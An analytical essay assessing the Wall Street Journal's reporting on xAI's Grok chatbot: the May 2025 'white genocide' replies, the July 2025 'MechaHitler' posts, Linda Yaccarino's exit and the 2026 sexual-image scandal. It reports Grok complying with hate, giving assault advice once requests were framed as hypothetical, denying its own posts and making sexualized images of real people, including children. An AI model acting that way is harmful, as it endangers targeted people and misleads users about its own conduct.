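# The Wall Street Journal's reporting on Grok's failures and xAI's safety practices

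## Grok, xAI and the Journal's main stories

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, and also the name of the language models behind it. People can use it privately in an app or on a website, or publicly on X (formerly Twitter), where it replies when someone tags its account. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, in July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and violent advice, and around the start of 2026 people used its image tools to make sexual pictures. The Wall Street Journal reported on these failures, the departure of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, and complaints about xAI's safety work from people inside the company and the US government.

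Musk's reasons for building a chatbot were partly political. In April 2023 he told Fox News that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be politically correct and to say untruthful things, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. His alternative was to be "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth above all. It came out as Grok on November 3, 2023, and Musk pitched it as less "woke" than its competitors. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised wit, "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. The company also called Grok a very early beta product, the best it could do with two months of training.

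Musk also had a practical motive. He had bought Twitter about a year earlier and wanted to use its posts, comments and images to train a language model, Saeedy (2025) reported in the Journal article *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. Grok's knowledge of what people were posting on X at that moment was also a selling point.

Being willing to answer spicy questions isn't dangerous in itself, and plenty of users find other chatbots preachy. But developers make their models refuse some requests for reasons of taste or politics and others to prevent real harm. Loosening the refusals based on taste or politics without also loosening those meant to prevent harm is harder than the launch announcement suggested.

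### Why a public reply is different

In a private chat, a vile answer is probably seen only by the user who asked the question. On X, Grok's reply appears in the thread under the original post, where the person it concerns and everyone else can read it, and any of them can tag Grok again to push it further. Users also call on Grok to settle arguments. Vranica, Saeedy and Toonkel (2025) noted in *Yaccarino's Break From Musk Was Months in the Making* that people on X can have it respond to posts or fact-check them. A bad answer can therefore be taken as a ruling in an argument, and it may be about someone who never asked Grok anything.

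In a private chat, the user supplies the whole conversation, but when Grok replies publicly on X, strangers can see its output and also supply part of its input. Some of them are joking, lying or trying to provoke the chatbot.

Grok's public replies help reporters because they leave a record. In May 2025 journalists could read its posts about South Africa before xAI had explained them, and Newsday (2025) ran an Associated Press report that covered both the posts and the company's explanation. Outsiders can learn much less from private conversations unless they leak, as some have. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the US defense secretary that hundreds of thousands of private Grok chats had appeared on Google the year before.

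### Who owns Grok and X

xAI, which makes Grok, and X, the site where Grok posts, were originally separate companies under Elon Musk. Musk bought Twitter, now X, in late 2022. *Chaos continues at Elon Musk's X with departure of CEO Linda Yaccarino* (Alpert, 2025) gives the price as $44 billion. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 AI researchers and announced it that July, according to Quartz. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that ties a business to a public purpose as well as to profit, but it had dropped that status by May 2024.

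xAI and X merged in March 2025, according to Fortune's *X-odus* (2026). Musk said the all-stock deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Both companies were private and Musk controlled them, so these figures are not market prices in the ordinary sense. His figure for X is also lower than the Journal's. Vranica and colleagues wrote that a round of fundraising over the winter had lifted X's value from an estimated $10 billion to about $44 billion, less than a month before the merger. Most of the gap is due to debt, because Musk had started from $45 billion and subtracted the $12 billion that X owed.

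On February 2, 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, again for stock. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the deal while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. xAI accounted for $250 billion of the $1.25 trillion. The AI division is now called SpaceXAI. Nine days after the sale, Fortune reported that half of xAI's founding team had left.

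The merger matters more to the safety story than the sums involved, because since March 2025 one company has both produced Grok's posts and run the site that is supposed to moderate them. Before that, X's managers could in principle have treated Grok as a problem account owned by another company. Even reporters confuse the two companies. The Journal had to correct Saeedy's article, which at first said that X, rather than xAI, had released a new version of Grok.

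### How a few words can change thousands of replies

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

The calculation depends on an enormous set of numbers that engineers adjust during training. They adjust them until the model predicts huge quantities of text well, much of it from the internet, and then again so that it favors the kind of answer they rate highly. Once training ends, the numbers stay the same for every user, and anything else that shapes a reply has to come in as text. When somebody tags Grok, that text includes the user's question, the post it refers to, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that xAI writes and the user normally doesn't see.

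In an invented example, a resident posts that the town's new footbridge is a death trap and that the council knows it. Someone tags a chatbot and asks whether this is true. The chatbot's system prompt contains the line "Answer in a neutral tone", and it replies that the bridge passed its inspection in March. Then an engineer who wants livelier replies changes the line to "Match the tone of the post you are answering". In the text the model learned from, furious posts about councils are more often followed by more fury than by inspection reports, so the chatbot now replies that the council will have blood on its hands.

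Nobody told the model to accuse the council, or even mentioned councils. Under a post about sourdough, the new line would have produced harmless cheerfulness, so it would have looked fine if the engineer had tested it on posts like that. Under a post by a neo-Nazi, it could produce something much worse than a slur on the council. The edit applies to every thread at once, without retraining, and its effect in each depends on the posts already there. It can also conflict with other lines in the prompt, such as one about accuracy, and the engineer may not know in advance which one the model will follow.

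In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI traced Grok's bad replies in July 2025 to a few lines of instructions, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company's engineers found these lines partly by ablation, which means removing pieces and checking whether the behavior changes.

Training probably also contributed to the replies, since a prompt can only draw on what training has put into the model. Morrow and Eadicicco reported for CNN, in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, that the replies were likely the result of xAI's decisions about training. Outsiders can check the prompt far more easily than the training. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the May 2025 failure, but Saeedy pointed out that the measures its engineers use to tell Grok what counts as a good answer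 were not public. Even if xAI published everything, it would be hard to trace Grok's behavior to its causes. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the problem to reading a brain scan, where you can have the picture and still not understand what is going on inside.

### The vocabulary of AI safety

Developers try to prevent harmful replies with guardrails. The word covers training a model to refuse certain requests, instructions in the system prompt, and filters that check a request or an answer separately from the model. When xAI announced in July 2025 that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", it was promising a guardrail at the last possible point, between the model's output and the public. Guardrails commonly fail through over-compliance, where the model goes along with a user it ought to refuse or contradict. (A model can also err the other way and refuse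 harmless questions, which is roughly what Musk disliked about the competition.)

A developer can test its guardrails through red teaming, which means attacking its own system before anyone else does. The testers might disguise a dangerous request as fiction or gradually weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation. The developer then tries to block the attacks that worked.

Outsiders can learn about such work from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks the developer will test for and what it will do if a model crosses some threshold, for instance by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. A system card, or model card, is the developer's report on how it tested a particular model and what it found. Both are useful, but both are the company's own account. A framework may be vague about what the company will do when a model crosses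 a threshold, and a card can omit any mention of tests the company didn't run.

### What the Journal published

Four Journal stories matter most here, and a reader can check some of them much more easily than others.

On July 9, 2025, the day Yaccarino announced her resignation, Vranica and colleagues published their account of how her relationship with Musk had broken down. It relies largely on current and former employees and on "people familiar with the situation", the usual newspaper phrase for sources the reporters know but don't name. Yaccarino, X and Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to the reporters. The story may well be right, but readers have to trust the Journal's judgment of its sources, and some details come from a single unnamed person.

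Saeedy's article on Grok followed on July 10 and was sourced differently. It relies mainly on Grok's posts on X and the dated record of changes to its published prompts, both of which other people could look up. It names the people it quotes, including Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney who was the subject of some of the violent posts. Neither xAI nor X responded to requests for comment. The article also describes the May 2025 failure. The Journal's podcast devoted an episode to Grok, also in July.

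The third story, by Wells, appeared on January 8, 2026, during the uproar over Grok's image editing. Wells again relied on insiders, this time to report on disputes over safety at xAI.

The last of the four is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which Ramachandran, Somerville and Ramkumar published on February 27. Its opening lines, which GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot* reproduces, attribute the warnings to "people familiar with the matter" and say the warnings came before the Pentagon decided to allow Grok in classified settings. The article relies partly on unnamed people, who described government reviews that the public cannot read, one of them classified. But the reporters also quoted a written report by the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies,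 and printed on-the-record replies from officials who defended the government's use of Grok. About two weeks later, Warren repeated several of the findings in her letter and cited the Journal for them, so the letter doesn't independently confirm them.

In early November 2025 the Journal's Saeedy, Jin, Glazer and Peterson reported that Musk was so absorbed in catching up in the AI race that he held Tesla meetings at xAI, according to a summary on TipRanks. The Journal also reported that month on Ani, a flirtatious animated companion that Musk had helped to design. Employees felt "compelled" to hand over biometric data to train Ani and other avatars, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*.

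In May 2026 the Journal reported on Grok's popularity. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers* repeats the main figures. Downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, though the uproar over Grok's image editing that January may have inflated the first number. In a survey of more than 260,000 Americans who use AI, 0.174% said they paid for Grok, almost exactly the same share as a year earlier. Former employees told the Journal that the racier features were meant to get people to use Grok more. If so, some of the permissiveness that worried safety staff was there for business reasons.

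All of this is news reporting. The Journal's opinion pages have separate editors, and a column there about Musk would be weaker evidence. MarketWatch also belongs to Dow Jones, and its articles can appear beside the Journal's on the same news service, but it publishes independently of the newspaper, according to a notice under Alpert's piece on Yaccarino. The two outlets covered her exit differently. Alpert wrote that Yaccarino gave no reason for leaving, which was true of her public statement, while the Journal's reporters had reasons from people close to her.

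The Journal also had a record of getting people around Musk to talk. Its staff won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting for stories about Musk's politics, drug use and private conversations with Vladimir Putin (The Pulitzer Prizes, 2025). Glazer, one of the reporters on the November 2025 story, was among those who accepted the prize. This record is some reason to take the paper's unnamed sources on Musk's companies seriously, though any one of them could still have been wrong about xAI.

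## Public posts and published instructions: the failures of May and July 2025

Saeedy worked mainly from public posts and published prompts, so his central facts are easy to check. His explanation of why Grok behaved as it did in July is weaker, and it doesn't match the one xAI gave less than two days after the article came out.

### The "white genocide" replies

For several hours on Wednesday, May 14, people who tagged Grok about almost anything got a paragraph about South Africa. Saeedy cites questions about the New York Knicks roster, and The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* cites a video of a cat drinking water. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid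 song.

The replies hedged on the claim. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes one sent to a user who had asked about a baseball pitcher's pay. It called white genocide "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had rejected the idea. The replies' irrelevance and similarity pointed to human intervention. A chatbot's answers normally vary from one run to the next, but these kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and done it badly, so that it appeared far more often than intended. The subject also suggested human involvement, since Musk, who was born in South Africa, often posted about it, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees.

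*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported Grok's statement that xAI had told it to accept the white genocide narrative. The statement is weak evidence because chatbots make things up, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out, and that includes claims about their own instructions.

xAI explained itself late on Thursday. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt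 without review, and to hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible. Nor did it disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

All this fits Golbeck's guess, but outsiders couldn't check it. The public log of prompts begins with the repaired version, and xAI described the offending instruction in its statement without quoting it.

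The Journal's main stories on Grok cover the May failure only in retrospect, in a few sentences by Saeedy eight weeks later, though the paper may have run a shorter item at the time. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reported the failure the day it happened. Saeedy mentions the unauthorized change and the decision to publish prompts, but he leaves out the bypassed review and the promise of round-the-clock monitoring. Both omissions matter because by July xAI had supposedly fixed its review process and hired people to monitor Grok.

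### February's change to the prompt

xAI had blamed an employee before. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the explanation of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. An employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed it once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk was not involved at any point.

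The public learned more about the February change than about the one in May. It knew the wording, and Babuschkin gave a partial motive, saying the employee thought the line would help. Both edits suited Musk, since February's protected his reputation and May's promoted one of his favorite subjects. This raises the possibility that someone was trying to please him, though there is no evidence that he ordered either edit. Babuschkin's account also implies that in February one person could alter the live prompt alone. By May xAI had a review process, and someone got around it, which is harder to explain as a newcomer's misunderstanding.

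Babuschkin took the February episode as proof that open prompts worked. But xAI may have had other ways to change Grok's answers. The Decoder (2025) reported that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. Further training or software that adjusts the model's output could cause such a change without appearing in a published prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those controls too.

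### From Musk's complaint to "MechaHitler"

The first prompt that xAI put on GitHub told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Saeedy dates the upload to May 16, but the AP reported seeing the same words on GitHub on May 15. The prompt didn't produce the chatbot that Musk wanted. In June, Grok told a user who asked about political violence in the United States that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. On June 17 Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it.

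Grok's answer was right. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) said the pattern went back to at least 2001. Saeedy quotes both Grok and Musk without telling readers which of them was right. This is a gap in his article, because it matters whether Musk was correcting an error or objecting to an accurate answer he disliked.

On June 21 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. The replies Czopek collected included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly.

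Two days later, on Sunday, July 6, xAI uploaded a completely rewritten prompt. xAI now instructed Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which goes much further than not deferring to them blindly. Fortune (2025), which dates the change to Monday, reported an apparent tilt to the right, including a reply that mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the US government.

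Grok's behavior got far worse on Tuesday, July 8. The fullest reconstruction is *MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. *MechaHitler* reports that the first abusive replies went to Polish users on Tuesday morning, European time. At about 8 a.m. in California, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and someone tagged Grok. Grok treated the Jewish surname as an explanation for the post. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it was soon calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Grok also claimed to recognize the account's owner in a screenshot from a video. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, so Grok had apparently attributed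 the post to an unrelated person.

The Journal's article opens with another target, Will Stancil. Users asked Grok how to break into his home and sexually assault him, and it publicly gave them advice that drew on his posting habits. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok refused at first but complied when users presented the assault as hypothetical, while occasionally adding that rape is a crime. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts and that he was considering legal action against X. In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily said a judge might see merit in holding a developer responsible when its AI tool defames someone. Defamation is a different complaint from Stancil's, however. When Morrow and Eadicicco asked Grok about the posts the next day, it denied having threatened anybody,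 which is another reason to discount its confession in May.

xAI disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, early evening on the East Coast. About an hour later Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech. That night, according to the GitHub logs, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line. On Wednesday, hours after Yaccarino announced her resignation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

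xAI launched Grok 4 the same night, without a safety report. Saeedy's article first credited the release to X, an error the Journal corrected. The corrected article still says X announced the measures against hate speech, but the announcement named xAI.

### What the prompt log can prove

Saeedy describes the complaint, the new line of July 6, the posts of July 8 and the deletion that night. He also writes that small changes to prompts and guardrails can have highly unpredictable results, "as happened with Grok". Most readers will conclude that the new line caused the posts, though Saeedy never says so outright.

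There is good evidence for part of that chain. The New York Times later tested Grok's answers under successive versions of its prompt, as The Decoder reported. After the July 6 change, Grok claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, the reverse of the answer that had angered Musk. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. So editing the prompt shifted Grok's political answers roughly in the direction Musk wanted. But praising Hitler is far more extreme than giving a slanted answer about political violence, and the Times test doesn't show that the edits led to it.

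The timing also makes it harder to blame the July 6 line alone. xAI uploaded it on Sunday, but in the video reconstruction by 80,000 Hours, the meltdown starts overnight between Monday and Tuesday. The video also shows a Monday exchange in which Grok stays factual and neutral even when the user provokes it. A single exchange chosen by the filmmakers is weak evidence, but it suggests that something else changed on Monday night.

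xAI's deletion of the line about political incorrectness proves very little about whether the line caused Grok's behavior. xAI had already switched off Grok's text replies, so nobody could see whether they would have improved without it. Any company in that much trouble would have deleted the line, whether or not it was the cause.

### xAI blames a code update

Late on Friday, July 11 (July 12 on the East Coast), xAI apologized and gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, and the update had added a set of deprecated instructions (ones no longer supposed to be in use) to what Grok received. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until almost exactly when xAI cut off the replies.

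xAI blamed three lines, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post, that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In the text that Willison posted, xAI says these lines made Grok put engaging answers ahead of its core values in some cases, and reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

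Saeedy was therefore right about the general point that changing a few words of instruction had produced extreme results. One of the lines xAI blamed closely resembles the line he found in the log, but it is a different line, added a day later. xAI says it was added by accident through a code update, whereas Saeedy was reading a published prompt that was only part of what Grok was running on. His sequence makes July 8 look like the result of something Musk had asked for, while xAI describes a technical slip. He could hardly have known about the code update when he wrote. The Journal's podcast returned to the story with him the following week, after xAI's statement. The description of the episode, *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Went Rogue*, raises the question of where Grok's guardrails were, which is fair on either account.

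xAI's explanation is specific, and it accounts for the overnight change better than the July 6 line does. But only xAI could run the experiments that identified the three lines, and it had an obvious interest in calling the episode an accident two days after launching a new model. An accident would also only partly excuse xAI, since somebody had written the deprecated instructions, presumably meaning to use them.

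I'm more doubtful about the statement's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes.

According to 80,000 Hours, a few hours after Grok's text replies came back, Musk gave up on fixing the problem with a better prompt because hours of trying kept producing a chatbot too left-wing for his taste. If the model had played no part, removing the bad instructions should have been enough to fix it.

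Musk's "too compliant" remark is consistent with xAI's statement, but it mentions only the part played by trolls. Persily had asked whether Grok's rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along, and he found mere trickery the less interesting possibility. By xAI's account, both were causes, because the instructions told Grok to match threads that trolls had written.

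### Black box or bad choices

The experts in the Journal's article stress how little anyone understands about these systems. Jacob Hilton makes the point with a comparison to a brain scan. Himanshu Tyagi, a co-founder of the AI company Sentient, told Saeedy that a chatbot with some of its guardrails off can end up voicing "the opinion of the whole internet".

CNN's experts put more of the responsibility on xAI. Jesse Glass, a researcher at Decide AI, granted that language models are black boxes but said there was detailed analysis of "how what goes in determines what goes out". He thought xAI had trained Grok disproportionately on conspiracy material. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, argued that a model can repeat conspiracy theories only if it has learned from them. He also said that adding words to a prompt sometimes does almost nothing and sometimes pushes a model past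 a tipping point. None of the experts had direct knowledge of xAI's methods, and they spoke before the company disclosed the code update.

The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest, and Tyagi appears in both articles. Nobody could have predicted "MechaHitler", but a company that trains a model on the internet's worst arguments and then tells it to be provocative can expect some kind of trouble. CNN's emphasis seems more useful than Saeedy's talk of black boxes, which makes the failure sound a little too much like bad luck. If small edits have unpredictable effects, that is a reason to test them before millions of people see the results, and experts told CNN that xAI might not have tested this update thoroughly.

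The safeguards xAI promised in May worked poorly in July. Despite the round-the-clock monitoring, xAI said it noticed the bad replies only on the morning of July 8, and it let Grok keep posting text until mid-afternoon. The extra checks were meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but this change came through other code. Publishing the prompts let reporters find the July 6 line within days, but it didn't alert them to the instructions that xAI later blamed.

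On July 15 xAI changed the prompts again, for Grok 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the new model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said, so the company added an instruction to rely on its own analysis.

It's unclear whether the "politically incorrect" line remained in Grok's instructions. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes it as part of Grok 4's instructions, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI seemed to have removed it. The two articles may describe different versions of the instructions. If MediaPost was right, xAI was using the line again a week after deleting it, and presumably didn't regard it as the cause of the July 8 posts.

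## Accounts from insiders: Yaccarino's exit and disputes over safety at xAI

On July 9, 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler, Linda Yaccarino announced that she was leaving X. The Journal's account, published that evening, focuses on money, status and a difficult boss, and mentions Grok's posts only briefly. The timing and some headlines suggested that the posts had caused her exit. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Plunged Into Chaos as CEO Abruptly Quits*, for example, put it in the middle of a "Hitler" storm.

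### Yaccarino's two years at X

Musk hired Yaccarino from NBCUniversal in 2023 to win back advertisers, who had once supplied nearly 90% of the company's revenue, according to Semafor's *Linda Yaccarino steps down as CEO of X* (2025). Many had stopped spending because of Musk's looser moderation. Vranica and colleagues credit her with hiring new sales executives, smoothing out a payment issue with Google and pushing for tools that let brands control what appeared next to their ads. She also used legal threats. The business recovered somewhat. Hinchliffe and Braun (2025), in *Linda Yaccarino brought some advertisers back to X*, cite a TechCrunch figure of a 62% rise in ad sales from the year before.

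Musk made Yaccarino's job harder. In 2023 he swore at departing advertisers in front of a conference audience. The Journal's sources said that he liked quick bulleted emails and Signal messages, and that her polished presentations frustrated him. They also said he pressed her in 2024 to fix the ad business faster. The Journal had earlier reported that Musk told staff in a January 2025 email that X was "barely breaking even". Musk denied sending it.

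In the fall of 2024, X hired Reza Banki, formerly of the streaming service Tubi, as finance chief. Banki had Musk's support and effectively replaced the head of finance Yaccarino had appointed. People who knew both Banki and Yaccarino said the two often clashed, and one said Banki questioned her spending on shows with celebrities. Banki didn't immediately respond to the Journal.

The Journal says, in its own voice, that the merger with xAI in March 2025 "effectively demoted" Yaccarino. Its main evidence is one person's account of xAI's next fundraising round, in which xAI executives presented the growth plan to investors and Yaccarino took no part. That alone wouldn't prove much, since the head of one division doesn't necessarily pitch the whole company. But nobody disputes that the merger put another company above hers.

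Earlier reporting makes the accounts of Yaccarino's limited authority more believable, because it can't be hindsight. A year before she left, Fortune (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that Musk had sent Steve Davis, who runs his tunneling company, to look at X's costs. Yaccarino's confidants called this a direct challenge to her authority. After her resignation, Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fortune she had been chief executive "in title only".

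Yaccarino told people close to her that it was a good time to leave because some advertisers had come back and X now mattered less to the combined company's revenue. But current and former employees told the Journal that her position looked increasingly shaky. Both accounts can be true, since an executive who knows she is losing ground has good reason to leave while results are good, and her friends would want to emphasize those results to reporters.

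### Did Grok drive her out?

NBC's reporting is the best evidence against the idea that Grok's antisemitic posts led to Yaccarino's resignation. Verdict's *Linda Yaccarino resigns as CEO of Elon Musk's X* (2025) repeats NBC's report, from a source familiar with the situation, that people had expected the resignation for more than a week. The Daily Beast cites NBC as reporting that she had been negotiating her exit for that long. Since she resigned on July 9, the negotiations would have begun by the beginning of July. xAI didn't rewrite Grok's prompt until July 6, and the antisemitic posts came two days later, so the posts can't have set her departure in motion if NBC's source was right.

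NBC's timing seems to rest on one person, but it fits the Journal's account, in which the trouble began well before July. Neither outlet found anyone who said Yaccarino quit over the posts.

Grok may have mattered in a smaller way. Its posts could have affected the day Yaccarino chose to announce her exit, and it had already embarrassed X in May. Her job was to persuade brands that their ads were safe on X, while a chatbot she apparently didn't control was posting there under the company's name. She very likely minded, but no source in the Journal's article describes her complaining about it. Duffy was right to write in CNN's *Linda Yaccarino is leaving Elon Musk’s X after two years as CEO* that a connection wasn't clear.

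### Counting the images

The Journal's next big story from insiders was about Grok's editing of photos. Around the end of 2025, X users discovered they could tag Grok under a photo of a real person and have it publish a version showing that person in less clothing or none. Like Grok's text replies, these images appeared publicly, often under the victim's own post. Most of the victims were women, and some were children.

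*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026), published on the website Lawfare, traces Grok's history of sexual content. Branch is an advocate at the campaign group Public Citizen and not a neutral observer. Grok's new image generator was already producing nonconsensual sexual pictures in August 2024. In February 2025 Musk invited users to post their most "unhinged" adult material from Grok, and by mid-2025 people were asking it to "remove her clothes". After the "MechaHitler" episode, xAI introduced animated companions, including the flirtatious Ani. Branch writes that users under 18 could access them. xAI also gave its image and video generator a "Spicy Mode", which allowed sexual material.

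Wells's article of January 8 gives two counts of what followed. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analyzed one day of Grok's output and found about 7,750 suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or roughly 130 a minute. Copyleaks, which makes software for identifying AI-generated content, detected about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two counts included. "Suggestive or nudifying" is a wide category that could include pictures people asked Grok to alter of themselves. Copyleaks was looking for images made without consent, and researchers usually have to guess about consent from the picture and the thread. It also counted only what it detected. Oh's figure therefore better measures how much sexual imagery Grok was making, while the Copyleaks figure is closer to a cautious minimum for abuse. One day's count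 also can't show how long the rate lasted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors online abuse, later gave an even larger estimate of about 3 million sexualized images. Branch says Grok made them in "just a few days", but at Oh's rate it would have needed about 16 days. Either the pace rose after Oh's count or the two figures cover different things. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the same organization for at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Branch describes that number as part of an estimate, so "at least" is too strong, but the number of children would be very large even if the estimate were far off.

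The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and works to have it removed, provided a different kind of evidence. Its analysts reported finding criminal images of young girls on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. Trained analysts can reliably judge whether such images are criminal, but Grok's role is less certain because it rests on the users' claims.

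### What former employees told Wells

Former xAI employees told Wells that the company had anticipated the problem with Grok's pictures. They said that xAI loosened its rules on sexual material, and that people used Grok more as a result. According to them, staff warned that users would use Spicy Mode to harass people, and critics of the approach were driven out. The heads of product safety and legal affairs both left in the weeks before the tool's release.

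Of these claims, the two departures are the easiest to confirm, but confirming them doesn't show why they happened, since senior people often leave young companies and xAI was losing founders too. If staff did warn about harassment, there are probably messages or meeting notes that a court could obtain. "Driven out" is a judgment, and a manager might describe the same events as a disagreement followed by a resignation. Former employees may have grievances, but they are also nearly the only people who could know what happened.

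The outside counts show that the harm happened on a huge scale, but they can't show that anyone at xAI predicted it, as staff said they had.

A Washington Post report from February 2026, cited by Vergnolle, gives some support to the claim that xAI neglected safety. The Post reported, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A team that small would struggle to review a feature that let users publicly generate images of strangers undressed, though its size doesn't prove indifference, because other engineers may work on safety as part of their jobs.

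The Journal's sources also offered a commercial motive, and Virginia and Oregon have since made a similar accusation in court. The states sued SpaceX and X Corp. on November 23, 2026, alleging that the companies deliberately kept Grok's guardrails weak to attract users to a lagging product. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article, reports that the complaints cite safety instructions to presume good faith. The instructions reportedly also said that the words "teenage" and "girl" didn't necessarily refer to a minor. If the states can show that xAI gave Grok those instructions, they will have much stronger evidence than a former employee's memory.

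### xAI blames the users

Musk mainly blamed the users who typed the requests. Early in January he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok. xAI sent reporters an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

xAI has acted on its threat against users at least once. In July 2026 it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualize pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). People who make such images deserve much of the blame, but xAI decided which requests Grok would fulfill, and it could block these requests for all users at once, as it partly did within weeks.

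The day after Wells's article, X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the tools, but those who still could were now paying X for access. On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Mondaq reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, confirmed X had introduced measures to keep the account from making intimate images of people.

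They didn't end the problem. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even after users said the people in them had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) noted in October. That month, Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds during a public hearing on AI safety.

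### Investigations without a verdict

By early December 2026, eleven months after the uproar, the main European investigations had produced no finding against X or xAI over the images.

Ofcom opened its case on January 12. In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, after X fixed a gap in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional notice that X broke the law. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to have the site blocked.

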